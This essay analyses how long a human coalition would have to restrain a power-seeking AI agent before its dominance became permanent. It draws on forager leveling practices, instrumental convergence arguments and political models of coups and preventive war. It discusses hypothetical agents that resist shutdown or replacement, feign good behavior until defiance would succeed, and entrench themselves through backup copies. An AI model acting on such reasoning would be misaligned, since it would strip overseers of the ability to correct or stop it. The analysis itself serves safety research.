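# How long people would have to stop an AI agent before its dominance becomes permanent

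## What leveling means and what the window is

Leveling is action by a group to stop one of its members from gaining or keeping power over the rest. Anthropologists use the word mostly for small hunter-gatherer bands, which have no police, courts or formal leaders but seldom end up with a ruler. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has applied the idea to artificial intelligence. If an AI system began to gain power over people, they might also have to act together against it, and they might have only a limited time to do so.

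A small case of leveling comes from the Utku, a band of fewer than three dozen nomadic hunters in the Canadian Arctic, with whom the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived in the 1960s. A man named Inuttiaq led their Christian services, and he began telling the congregation to stand at certain points. People stood at first, but more and more of them ignored him until most of the band was doing so, and he gave up.

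Standing in church takes little effort. Christopher Boehm retells the episode in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) and assumes that the band saw little threat in the order itself but worried about where such boldness might lead. Inuttiaq never lost his temper, and his neighbors told Briggs that a man like that could kill if he ever did become angry. They were careful with him individually, but as a congregation they could simply stay seated when he told them to stand.

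Boehm calls a person who tries to gain power over the group an upstart. An upstart may bully people, keep too much meat, give direct orders or use a reputation for magic to get his way. When the rank and file unite to hold upstarts down, Boehm calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy. The weak combine to dominate the strong, and on Boehm's account they have to keep doing so to stay equal. His survey of forager societies found sanctions ranging from ridicule to execution. The harsher sanctions occur mainly in what he calls domination episodes, in which one person has already cowed the band and mild sanctions no longer work.

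### AI agents as possible upstarts

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Unlike Inuttiaq, who was one man in one iglu, a model can run as many copies at once, and shutting down one copy leaves the weights and the other copies unchanged.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts through software or machines. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith models such planning on a person arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco, who uses a picture of how the world works to choose actions that will get him there. Saying that an agent has "goals" need not imply that it has desires. Carlsmith requires only that the system work enough like a planner for people to predict its behavior by treating it as one.

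As of December 2026, AI agents work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there.

An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, much like an employee who steals from the company. An agent that makes mistakes while pursuing the intended goal is incompetent rather than misaligned, like an employee who gives a bad presentation. One of Carlsmith's examples of incompetence is a trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock.

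Most misalignment would not make an agent an upstart, either. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of them. People in the other town may suffer badly, but engineers can fix the fault. The system becomes the engineers' opponent if it also breaks into other computers to improve its calculations, or works to keep them from taking the grid away from it.

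### Why an agent might seek power

People usually expect such behavior because of an argument that philosophers call instrumental convergence, which holds that some things are useful for almost any goal. A robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do so once someone has switched it off, so staying on helps it fetch coffee, and would help just as much with nearly any other goal. The same reasoning applies to money, computing power, information and protection against having one's goals changed. An agent that plans well and understands its situation may therefore seek these things even if nobody built it to want them.

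Carlsmith cites a rudimentary example in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but rewarded neither team for using the blocks and ramps around them. The hiders learned to lock the blocks in place as barriers, and then to lock away a ramp they had no use for, because the seekers could climb it. The setting was simple and the designers were not trying to discourage this behavior, so the experiment provides little evidence about how hard it would be to train out.

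Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts the argument on a formal footing. He models an agent as moving through a tree of choices. From any point *t* in the tree the agent can bring about a certain set of lotteries, L(*t*), where a lottery is a list of final outcomes with a probability for each. If *u* measures how well an outcome serves the agent's goals, the point *t* is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery it can reach from there:

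u(*t*) = the maximum of u(*l*) over all lotteries *l* in L(*t*)

Suppose point A offers every lottery that point B offers, and some more. Whatever the agent's goals are, its best option at A is at least as good as its best option at B, and for some goals it is better. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, we should therefore think it more likely to choose A. In this sense, having more power means having a larger set of lotteries to choose from. An agent that is switched off has no further choices, while one that is still running can usually do nothing if that suits it best.

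Tarsney proves one limit of the result. Often neither of two sets contains the other, and then we can't predict which an agent would choose without knowing its goals. For example, suppose an agent facing a lottery over four outcomes can either eliminate one outcome, which leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each, or raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome and is content with the rest will eliminate the one it dislikes, while an agent that cares for only one outcome will raise the chance of that one.

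The exception is an agent that could get absolute power or something close to it, so that it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be worth having for almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of getting such power, and may predict rather little about agents in a crowded world where none can hope for it. Whether an agent will seek power is therefore hardest to predict while it is weak and has strong rivals, which is also when people could most easily stop it.

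A party can also gain power without gaining it over anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose all the toppings. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody has lost anything. Leveling is relevant only when parties want different things and will not give way, because only then does one party's power reduce another's.

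David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The degree of power-seeking matters too. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. To threaten humanity, an agent would have to be willing to permanently disempower everyone else to get what it wants. Misalignment alone does not imply such willingness, and some misaligned systems, such as one that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, are no cause for worry.

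In support, Thorstad points to the moral understanding of language models. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This seems like weak evidence. As Carlsmith observes, a capable system will know what behavior people are looking for whatever its own goals are, so a good answer shows that the system knows the right answer, but not that it would act on it.

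Carlsmith also answers the point about human restraint by noting that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Our restraint about power comes partly from conscience and partly from living among equals who would stop us. It is hard to say how much of it would remain in an agent that had no equals.

Thorstad's distinction still holds, because the argument gives a reason why an agent might seek power but does not show how strongly it would. In April 2021, Carlsmith himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent. A year later, he put it at more than 10 percent. Thorstad's objection affects how likely people are to need a window for leveling, but not how long that window would be.

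### The two ends of the window

The window for leveling is the time between the first sign that could justify action and the last moment at which action would work. Call these two moments *t*₁ and *t*₂. Let *R* be the time that a human coalition, meaning people, firms or governments acting together to restrain an agent, needs to get from the sign to effective action. That includes noticing the sign, arguing about it, agreeing on a response and carrying it out. The coalition acts in time if

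*R* < *t*₂ − *t*₁

For the Utku, the left side was tiny and the right side was large. This isn't guaranteed for AI, and the right side could even be negative if the first usable sign came after the last chance to act.

The more people would lose by acting on a sign, the stronger the sign they need to justify it. The Utku would have lost nothing by staying in their seats if they had misjudged Inuttiaq, so a trivial provocation was enough. People might lose as little by acting on some signs from AI systems. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. But withdrawing a system that thousands of businesses depend on is expensive, so people will want better evidence first, and better evidence tends to arrive later. This makes warning shots very important. These are AI incidents that reveal a danger while there is still time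 to act on it.

The window ends at the point of no return, whether or not anyone notices it. After that point, no action within people's means would restore control. If people have the means to restore control but cannot agree to use them, the delay counts toward *R*.

"Loss of control" is a more common phrase with a broader meaning. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report 2026 applies the phrase when at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. The window is still open if regaining control is very costly but possible. Carlsmith describes a system with so many backup copies that people could not destroy them all without some extreme step such as shutting down the internet. Governments would be in a terrible position, but they would not yet have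 passed the point of no return if they could still take that step and it would work.

People might also pass that point without any visible event. Carlsmith notes that an agent with long-term goals may have reason to keep behaving well for as long as open defiance is likely to fail. By the time it openly defies people, it may already be entrenched, meaning that those it dominates can no longer remove it. The date of any open takeover would therefore be a poor guide to when people last had a chance to stop it.

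### Timing and strength

The question here is whether there is a period in which people could still stop an AI agent, and whether that period is long enough. This is easy to confuse with the question of whether people could defeat an agent far more capable than themselves at all.

The balance of strength between people and the agent determines when the window closes. If people could always win, however late they started, it would never close. If they could not beat a vastly superior agent, they would have to act before it became one, or before it gained what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to disempower everyone else if it tried. Someone could doubt that people would beat such an agent and still be hopeful that they would act in time. Carlsmith adds that "better than human" is a long way from "able to do anything", and that an agent's success depends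 on the opposition it meets as well as its own abilities.

Four quantities then matter. The first is how early the danger becomes visible, which determines when the window opens. The next two are how fast the agent's power grows and how hard the agent is to remove once its copies have spread, which together determine when the window closes. The fourth is how long people take to act. These quantities have to be considered together. A coalition that needs six months to act would have ample time if the danger showed early in a takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it) that lasted for decades. In a takeoff of a few weeks, the window would close before the coalition could act.

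## How foragers stopped upstarts early, and what they did when they were late

Inuttiaq had barely begun to give orders when the Utku stopped obeying them. If foragers generally stopped upstarts because they acted this early, any delay in dealing with an AI agent would be worrying. If they could also recover from acting late, it matters how they did it and what made it possible.

Most of the evidence comes from Boehm. In 1981 and 1982 he worked through anthropologists' accounts of hundreds of societies without strong rulers. He looked for cases in which ordinary members used sanctions against somebody who dominated them or seemed about to, and for small societies in which somebody had dominated the others without being stopped.

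### Sanctions from gossip to execution

A band's mildest response to an upstart is gossip. People constantly discuss one another's conduct in private, and in effect they keep track of how every member behaves. Nobody intends gossip as a punishment, but everyone knows it goes on, and most people watch their behavior because of it. Through gossip, people also learn whether others share their worries, which they need to know before they can act together.

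Criticizing a person to their face is a stronger response. Among the Pintupi of Australia, one small community's leader began making decisions alone and seemed to think he was better than everyone else. Opinion turned against him, and then people told him so. Ridicule is harsher. When some Paliyan men in India tried to take charge in a crisis by invoking the gods, the others mocked both the men and the gods. A would-be chief among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, tried to persuade people to work for him, and they let him see that they found it funny.

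People can also ignore orders, as the Utku did in church. The Arapaho of North America let one leader they no longer respected keep his title, but ignored him when he tried to use it. Ostracism extends this treatment to everything a person says. The G/wi of the Kalahari Desert in southern Africa pretend not to hear an offender or misunderstand him on purpose, and after enough of this he may leave for another band.

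A band can depose a leader and let him stay on as an ordinary member, as the Coeur d'Alene of North America did. People can also leave him. Geronimo's Apache followers left when his plans became nearly suicidal, and the Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent. Desertion doesn't require the whole band to agree, since a single dissatisfied family can leave. Expulsion is harsher, and only execution is harsher still. In the Arctic, living alone meant almost certain death, although outcasts sometimes survived by forming their own colonies.

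Bands did not have to try these sanctions in order, but the harsher ones do more harm to the group as well as to the offender. Laughing at a man does the band no harm, and if he takes the hint, it still has a good hunter. If the band drives him out, it loses the meat he brings in, and killing him may lead to other deaths.

### Acting before there was much to stop

Some foragers acted before anyone had committed an offense. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded how the !Kung, another Kalahari people, treat a man who has killed a large animal. The hunter must not announce the kill. He sits quietly until somebody asks what he saw, then replies that he is no good at hunting and saw nothing, or maybe something tiny. The questioner then knows that the animal is big. When the others go to help carry the meat, they complain loudly about having come all that way for a pile of bones.

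The famous healer who explained this to Lee said that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to see himself as a chief and other people as his servants. Someday, the healer said, his pride will make him kill somebody. So people call his meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle."

The killing that the healer feared might be years away or might never happen, but the !Kung guard against it by teasing the hunter. Because the teasing is routine, they don't have to work out which hunters are dangerous. They need so little evidence that they can start leveling a young man almost as soon as he gets good at hunting.

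Another custom makes it harder for a good hunter to build on his success. The owner of the first arrow to hit the animal gets the credit for the kill and the job of sharing out the meat, even if he was not on the hunt. Because the !Kung often trade arrows, the best hunters don't always share out the meat from their own kills.

This treatment of good hunters is stricter than what people usually do. *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* (Cheng, 2020) distinguishes dominance, or rank based on fear, from prestige, or rank that others freely grant to someone with useful skills. Coalitions commonly form against dominance but seldom against prestige, because people want to benefit from a skilled person's abilities. A successful hunter has prestige, but the !Kung ridicule him anyway because they expect prestige to turn into dominance. A group without such a custom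 would tend to leave a useful member alone until he began to coerce people, and by then ridicule might no longer be enough to stop him.

Even an early response could be slow. The Utku put up with Jean Briggs for more than a year before they ostracized her. They had adopted her as Inuttiaq's daughter, and by their standards she was alarmingly bad-tempered. When slush fell from the roof of the iglu into her typewriter, she threw a knife into a pile of fish, and her visitors left at once. People dropped hints, and later she heard a pointed sermon about the evils of anger. They finally ostracized her after she argued heatedly on the band's behalf, without consulting the band, with visiting sportsmen who had ruined one of its two canoes and wanted to borrow the other. For the next three months people remained polite but hardly visited her.

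Boehm thinks it is significant that the ostracism began when Briggs tried to speak for the whole group. Waiting that long seems to have done no harm, because she was not using the time to gain power and so was no harder to ostracize after a year than in her first month.

Her case also shows how little harm it could do to shun someone by mistake. The Utku had partly misunderstood her, since she had been angry for their sake. After someone explained this, they gradually let her back in. Boehm himself was shunned for even less in 1961, when he visited a Navajo medicine man as a student and gave him a watermelon about ten minutes after arriving. The Navajo, who by then lived mainly by herding, thought such haste very aggressive. Whenever Boehm came back, the medicine man was out. He probably overreacted, but the only lasting damage was to some research on mental illness.

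### When a band had waited too long

In a domination episode these methods fail because somebody has to go first. Whoever criticizes a man who has already killed people may be the next to die. If the man is a shaman, his critics may also expect him to attack them by magic. Everyone in the band might want him gone and still have good reason to keep quiet. As Cheng describes the general problem, the whole group benefits from bringing down a dominator, but those who confront him may face retaliation. The dominator can make confronting him even harder by turning his allies on dissenters, restricting information or setting people against one another.

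In Boehm's cases, bands that had reached this point usually resorted to killing the upstart. He might kill his attacker first, or his relatives might feel bound to avenge him and set off a chain of killings. Foragers also regard killing a member of one's own group as a serious wrong, so the band had to agree that this killing was an exception.

To reduce the risk of revenge, Arctic bands had the whole group agree on a killing, and one of the target's own male relatives usually carried it out. This put the people most likely to avenge the dead man on the side of those who had killed him. The Iliaura of Australia dealt with the risk differently. When they wanted to get rid of a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic, they handed him over to a revenge party from the neighboring Arunta.

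Sometimes the killing went badly. Lee describes a !Kung man who had killed repeatedly and intimidated the people around him. They attacked him in daylight with little planning, and there were other casualties.

Stopping an upstart could be much easier among the Hadza, as the anthropologist James Woodburn pointed out. Hadza men own weapons that can kill large game, so any of them can ambush and kill a man he fears, or kill him while he sleeps. The killer runs little risk if he does it efficiently. Woodburn was describing what Hadza men could do, and the possibility may have restrained people even when nobody acted on it.

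A killing also did not always require the whole band. In one of the Arctic colonies of outcasts, a man took another man's wife and taunted him about it, then took a second man's wife and forbade her husband even to speak to her. One of the husbands and another man killed him.

One band may have failed to stop an upstart. Early Scandinavian explorers in Greenland described a physically powerful shaman who had killed several times and whose frightened band treated him with great respect. Nobody had removed him by the time the observations ended. Boehm guessed that somebody eventually did, or that the Greenlanders were for some reason exceptional, but he offered no evidence for either guess. He knew of no nomadic band in which such a man had ruled for life or passed his power to a successor. He said he would be happy to learn of one, because it might explain how some foragers came to have permanent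 rulers.

### What kept late action possible

However frightening a dominator was, he had only one body, and he had to sleep among people who hunted large animals. They already had the weapons and skills to kill him and needed only to catch him off guard. His power also depended heavily on his reputation and ended when he died. He typically had no store of food to control and no office to leave to a son, so he was not entrenched in the way a king can be.

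People also had to be able to plan without the upstart finding out. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, thinks that this ability mattered more than weapons. He uses the term "targeted conspiratorial killing" for cases where several people agree in advance to kill a particular member of their group. Chimpanzees sometimes gang up on a group member and kill him, but Wrangham argues that they cannot organize the killing of a despot because they cannot talk.

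Wrangham's case against weapons as the explanation rests on dates. Human ancestors had good spears by 400,000 years ago, but the earliest signs that humans were becoming less aggressive date from about 300,000 years ago, when there was no known improvement in weapons. These signs are changes in fossil skulls, such as smaller molars and shorter faces, that resemble the effects of domestication on animals. Wrangham infers that language had by then become good enough for subordinates to conspire, and that they began killing the most aggressive men. He acknowledges in a companion paper, *The Execution Hypothesis for the Evolution of a Morality of Fairness* (2021), that any such account is necessarily speculative. The skulls might be evidence that aggression was declining, but they can't show that conspiracies were the reason, and nobody knows how often people executed one another in that period.

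The more useful part of his argument is the assumption that subordinates always benefit from killing a selfish dominator if they can do it with little risk or effort, and before the dominator can form a counter-coalition. He admits that nobody appears to have formally modelled when this is true. The assumption is partly close to a truism, since people obviously gain from getting rid of someone who only takes from them if it is easy to do. It is harder to say when it will be easy. Other theorists have also suggested that subordinates can do better by keeping a dominant individual who contributes to joint efforts, which the assumption does not cover.

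Even late action had a deadline, because it required that the dominator not yet have a coalition to defend him. Two men with a plan could kill someone whom everyone feared and nobody supported, but if he had followers ready to fight for him, the same attack might have started a war. In the successful killings that Boehm describes, the band had waited too long for ridicule to work, but the dominator still had little or no support.

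### How far the evidence goes

Boehm acknowledges the weaknesses of his survey. He did not draw a statistical sample, because too few ethnographies describe these conflicts in any detail. He examined scores of them to find a few dozen usable reports, and he covered perhaps half of what exists in English or French. Among those reports he counted executions on three continents and desertions on two, so his belief that nomadic foragers everywhere use the same range of sanctions is an extrapolation. He also thinks many of the execution reports came from stories that bands told about their past, which no anthropologist could check.

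The survey probably understates how much leveling happened early. A visitor who stays for a year or two and speaks the language imperfectly can easily miss a cool greeting or a pointed joke, whereas people may tell the story of a killing for generations. The survey may also understate executions, because colonial governments interfered with them, so it is impossible to say how often bands acted late.

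*Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (2023), a more systematic study, offers some indirect support. Garfield, Ringen and colleagues took one ethnography for each of 131 mostly non-industrial societies and recorded which kinds of punishment it mentioned. Physical punishment appeared in 38 percent, material punishment such as fines in 35 percent, execution in 34 percent and damage to reputation in 25 percent. Reputational punishment went with equality, although the researchers had expected it to go with social stratification. Execution had a moderate tendency to go with stratification.

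Reputational punishment came last, which is odd if mild sanctions were the usual ones. Garfield and colleagues suspect underreporting, because people often damage a reputation in private, where an ethnographer won't hear it. Ethnographies also almost never state that a punishment was absent, so the percentages are better treated as minimums. A bigger limitation for this report is that the study covered punishments for adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and offenses against religious and food rules, but not for attempts to dominate other people. It makes it more plausible that egalitarian groups rely on talk and shame, but it does not test how they handle upstarts. The result for execution is also a reminder that rulers execute people too, so capital punishment is not in itself evidence of leveling.

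*Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 666 observations of four African forager groups. In the three groups that lived closest to day to day, with little storage or long-term investment, people formed coalitions to suppress anyone who behaved as a superior. The fourth group used fewer methods of leveling. The paper also cites earlier research showing that sanctions against leaders typically require little of the people who impose them, and that exile is rare.

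They chose African groups partly because these are among the most egalitarian known. Their first search, which was worldwide, had turned up more descriptions of hierarchy than of equality. Several of the practices they identified work without sanctions. People who often move camp can't accumulate much property, and anyone who feels bullied can join another camp. Where everyone shares food and can get the materials for making tools, one person can't easily make others dependent. Boehm mostly credits vigilance, but these conditions may also have helped by keeping upstarts weak, which gave their neighbors plenty of time to stop them.

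Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, object that recent nomadic foragers are a poor guide to the human past in general. After the 1920s, for example, state-backed headmen of the neighboring Tswana took control of !Kung territory, and the !Kung's own leaders became less important. Earlier reports suggest that leadership had been hereditary, and one from 1928 credits leaders with considerable influence. By 1964, when Lee was counting !Kung camps, it may have been easy to keep leading men humble partly because outsiders had already taken over much of what leaders used to do.

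Singh and Glowacki also cite foragers who did not stop some people from dominating others. Garfield, Syme and Hagen compared 59 societies, 13 of them forager societies, and found coercive leadership among the foragers, though less often than in the other societies. Among the Khanti of western Siberia, shamans and elders reportedly treated poor people like slaves.

Their most awkward point for Boehm is that his later database of 150 forager societies left out settled foragers, who are more often hierarchical. He excluded them because he thought them unlike the people of the last ice age. But if a band failed to remove a dominator, settled down and became a small chiefdom, a database of nomads would not include it. Leveling would then seem to succeed almost every time, whatever the true rate of failure. Boehm's earlier survey is less exposed to this problem, because he was looking for nomadic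 bands that had given in and found only the doubtful case in Greenland. But he could not have found a band that gave in and later settled unless someone had recorded how its rulers came to power.

Other critics question how equal these societies were. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) find that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven areas of life, including leadership, gender and land. They would call a society egalitarian if most people in it can secure their own resources, status and autonomy. This fits research on the Hadza, who often end up with roughly equal shares because people demand them, and not only because others are generous, according to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought*. Wrangham argues that an alliance of men who could kill a tyrant could also kill anyone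 else, and that such alliances used this power to favor men over women and keep young men subordinate.

All this is a reason not to idealize forager bands, but it is less of a problem for the argument about timing. Leveling requires only that people defend their own independence against someone who threatens it, and they can do that out of self-interest.

Acting early was only part of why forager leveling worked. Foragers do seem to have acted early most of the time, with little trouble. When they were late, they usually still had a way to end an upstart's dominance, though it was dangerous and may not have worked in Greenland. The possibility of late action probably also helped the early sanctions work, since an upstart would have had less reason to listen to a group that couldn't remove him later. Boehm thinks that good !Kung hunters stay modest because they fear what the group might do.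 A hunter who ignored jokes that his kill was a pile of bones would have known that his neighbors had arrows and could kill him.

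## When delay makes a ruler or rival unstoppable

Like a !Kung hunter, a dictator has to fear the people around him, but he can weaken that threat in ways a hunter could not. He appoints officials, spends the state's money and commands its police, and he can use these powers to make himself harder to remove. If his allies wait too long to act against him, they may no longer be able to threaten him. Political scientists have modelled this problem and the similar one facing a state whose rival is growing stronger.

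### Dictators and their allies

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who shares power with a ruling coalition, such as generals or party bosses. No court can enforce their agreement, so the coalition's only real protection is the threat of a coup. The dictator can use his position to take a little more power than they agreed on, for example by putting a loyal friend in charge of a ministry.

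A dictator's allies see only part of what he does. When he appoints a new minister, they may not know whether he is starting to grab power or just chose someone good at the job. A coup is dangerous for the people who attempt it, so they will not stage one over every suspicion, and a careful or lucky dictator will get away with some steps toward more power. Each step makes a coup less likely to succeed, which makes the next one safer for him. Eventually he may have so much power that nobody believes the threat of a coup any more.

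Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the dictator's allies can still credibly threaten a coup, and established once they can't. A contested dictatorship can become established when the dictator takes one more small step and his allies let it pass for the same reasons they let earlier ones pass. This would help explain why some dictators fall quickly and others rule for decades.

The threat of a coup is real. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports Svolik's figures for changes of leader in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds of the changes broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved overt violence. But these figures cover only rulers who left office, so they don't measure how often the fear of a coup kept a ruler in check, or how often his allies missed their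 last chance to remove him.

Allies may also fail to act even when they all know what the ruler is doing, because each needs the others to act too. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik model a rebellion that succeeds only if more than a fraction ρ\* of the allies join it. An ally who stays loyal gets a benefit *b* if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. An ally who joins gets whatever the challenger is offering, less a punishment *r* if the rebellion fails. Each ally judges the challenger's offer slightly differently and doesn't know what the others think of it.

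Consider an ally who is exactly undecided. She has no idea whether most of the others find the offer more attractive than she does or less, so in this model every level of participation seems equally likely to her. She therefore puts the chance of failure at ρ\*. Staying loyal is worth ρ\**b* to her, and joining is worth the offer minus ρ\**r*. The two are equal when the offer is worth

s\* = ρ\*(*b* + *r*)

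and she joins only if it seems better than that. Suppose that loyalty pays 1, punishment costs 1 and half the allies are needed. Then she will join for anything above 1. If the ruler becomes strong enough to impose a punishment of 3, and strong enough that four-fifths of the allies must turn on him, she will want more than 3.2. The allies may dislike him no more and no less than they did before, but it now takes a much better offer to get them to move.

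Boix and Svolik argue that councils, parties and legislatures can help a ruler's allies, because it is easier to see that he has broken a rule than to discover what he does in secret. However, these institutions restrain him only as long as the allies could credibly rebel. When power shifts far enough toward the ruler, he abandons the institutions. Rules for AI agents might have the same limitation. They could make violations easier to spot, but someone would still need to be able to act on them.

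Sometimes the weaker members of a group have enough combined power to remove the strongest but won't do it, because they may turn on one another afterwards. Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate this with a model by Daron Acemoglu and others, in which any group can expel the rest if it has more power than they do, and nobody can promise not to expel their partners later. In one example, four people have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weaker ones have 12 between them, so they can expel the strongest. They can also trust one another afterwards, because if any two expelled the third, the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, which gives the weaker one a reason to refuse.

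If a fifth person with a power of 20 joins, the other four have 22 between them, which is enough to expel him. But the person with 10 knows that the other three would then expel him too, so he refuses to help, and the strongest member stays. Acemoglu and his coauthors suggest that the person with 10 resembles Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, whom the Soviet leadership removed soon after Stalin died. Gehlbach and colleagues compare the person with 20 to Stalin himself. A human coalition could likewise lose its chance to stop an AI agent before the agent was stronger than all of its opponents together. This could happen if one indispensable member, perhaps a government or a large company, feared its partners more than it feared the agent.

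### Rivals that cannot promise restraint

People might try to avoid a confrontation with an agent that is gaining power by making a deal with it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why such deals can fail even when both sides would benefit and know exactly how strong the other is.

He imagines two parties dividing a pie of size 1 in every period. Either can use force to secure a share of all the future pies, but fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. There is therefore always some peaceful division that both would prefer to a fight. The difficulty arises if party 1 is weak now and about to become strong. To keep party 2 from attacking while it has the advantage, party 1 has to promise it a good share of the future pies. Once party 1 is strong, it will want to break that promise, and no one can make it keep its word. Party 2 can see this coming. It will attack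 now if

δM₁(*t*+1) − M₁(*t*) > B − [M₁(*t*) + M₂(*t*)]

M₁(*t*) is what party 1 can be sure of getting from time *t* onward, by force if necessary, and M₂(*t*) is the same for party 2. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a benefit in the next period is worth today. B = 1/(1 − δ) is the value today of all the pies together. The left side measures how much stronger party 1 becomes in a single period. The right side is what would be left over if each party got only what it could take by force, so it measures how much they have to gain from peace.

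The inequality follows from the best offer party 1 can make. Party 1 can give up all of today's pie, which is worth 1. It can credibly offer only the part of the future pies that it could not take back by force, which is worth δ[B − M₁(*t*+1)] today. If M₂(*t*) exceeds the sum of these two amounts, party 2 does better by fighting. Rearranging the terms gives the condition above.

Powell also works through a simpler case in which two states dispute a territory and one state's chance of winning a war rises once, by an amount Δ. Write *c* for the fraction of the territory's value that a war would destroy. If the states care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining state will attack when

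Δ(1 − *c*) > *c*

If war destroys a fifth of the value at stake, the declining state will attack over any rise of more than 25 percentage points in its rival's power. A sudden rise of 30 points would therefore cause a war. If the same rise came in three steps of 10 points, with a chance to renegotiate before each one, no single step would be large enough to cause a war, because the rising state could keep compensating its rival. Peace therefore depends on how much power shifts between one round of bargaining and the next. An agent whose power grew a great deal between two meetings of its overseers would be hard to bargain with, even if they could have managed the same growth over ten years.

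A concession can also shift power. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, where whoever held the territory would be stronger in the next dispute. Giving an AI agent more computing power in return for good behavior could likewise make it harder to stop later.

Even an honest agent that fully intended to keep an agreement might have no way to show that it would do so once it no longer needed people's cooperation. The comparison with states is imperfect, because developers can retrain an AI model and no state can do that to its rival. If people could reliably check an agent's goals, its promises might be more credible than a state's. The roles could also be reversed if developers were about to replace an agent, because the agent would then be the party losing power and the one with a reason to act early.

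### Early action against the wrong target

Powell assumes that each side knows how strong the other is and will be. In practice, a government has to judge whether a threat is real while it can still act. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, was prepared to believe that this might be only the first step in an expansion eastward, but he added that "we should not rush to conclusions." Powell uses the case to show that better information doesn't always bring peace, since Britain's leaders became increasingly convinced that they could not accept Hitler's aims as those aims became clearer.

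Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to build weapons, not from economic growth. Weapons take time to build, and a stronger rival can attack before they are ready. If the rival can see everything, it doesn't need to attack, because the threat of attack will stop the program from starting. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientist Matthew Kocher gives the example of a Chinese navy able to operate worldwide. He reasons that the United States would easily notice such a fleet and have decades to respond.

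A state that can arm in secret may hope to finish a weapon before its rivals notice. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion alone and may end up attacking a state that has no weapons program.

Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* that this happened in 2003. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders no longer trusted their intelligence agencies to detect threats in time, so they demanded conclusive evidence that Iraq had disarmed. Saddam Hussein agreed in September 2002 to let UN inspectors back in, but the results were ambiguous. The United States invaded, and it became clear only afterwards that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Iraq may have found it hard to prove that it had none, and Saddam also had reasons to keep Iran, Israel and his opponents at home guessing.

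David Lake, another political scientist, blames the Iraq War on self-deception. In his view, the American government ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programs, and Saddam misjudged how determined the Americans were. If Lake is right, better monitoring alone would not have prevented the mistake, because leaders would have discounted what it showed.

The United States attacked Iraq, which turned out to have no nuclear weapons program, but did not attack North Korea, which had one. Debs and Monteiro explain that North Korea could do terrible damage to America's allies with its conventional weapons, so the United States had few good options against it even before it had nuclear ones. A human coalition could make the same error with AI agents by acting against a minor system that nobody depends on and sparing a more dangerous one that is built into the economy. Stopping an agent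 might also become more harmful than people were willing to accept well before its dominance became permanent.

### How leveling coalitions form

The discussion so far has treated the coalition as something that either acts or does not. Two models of early human groups address how a coalition forms.

*Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) simulates groups of 10 to 30 individuals who differ greatly in fighting ability. Pairs fight at random. In the standard version, each bystander has a 50 percent chance of noticing a fight and, at first, a 5 percent chance of helping any given fighter. Individuals who win together become more likely to help each other again, those who fight on opposite sides become less likely to, and these changes fade with time. The simulated individuals don't plan alliances or calculate their benefits.

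The number of people on each side matters a lot in these fights, because a side's strength is the average ability of its members multiplied by the square of their number. Its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total strength. Someone with an ability of 4 who fights alone against someone with an ability of 10 has a 29 percent chance of winning (4 in 14). One ally who also has an ability of 4 raises the chance to 62 percent, and two raise it to 78 percent.

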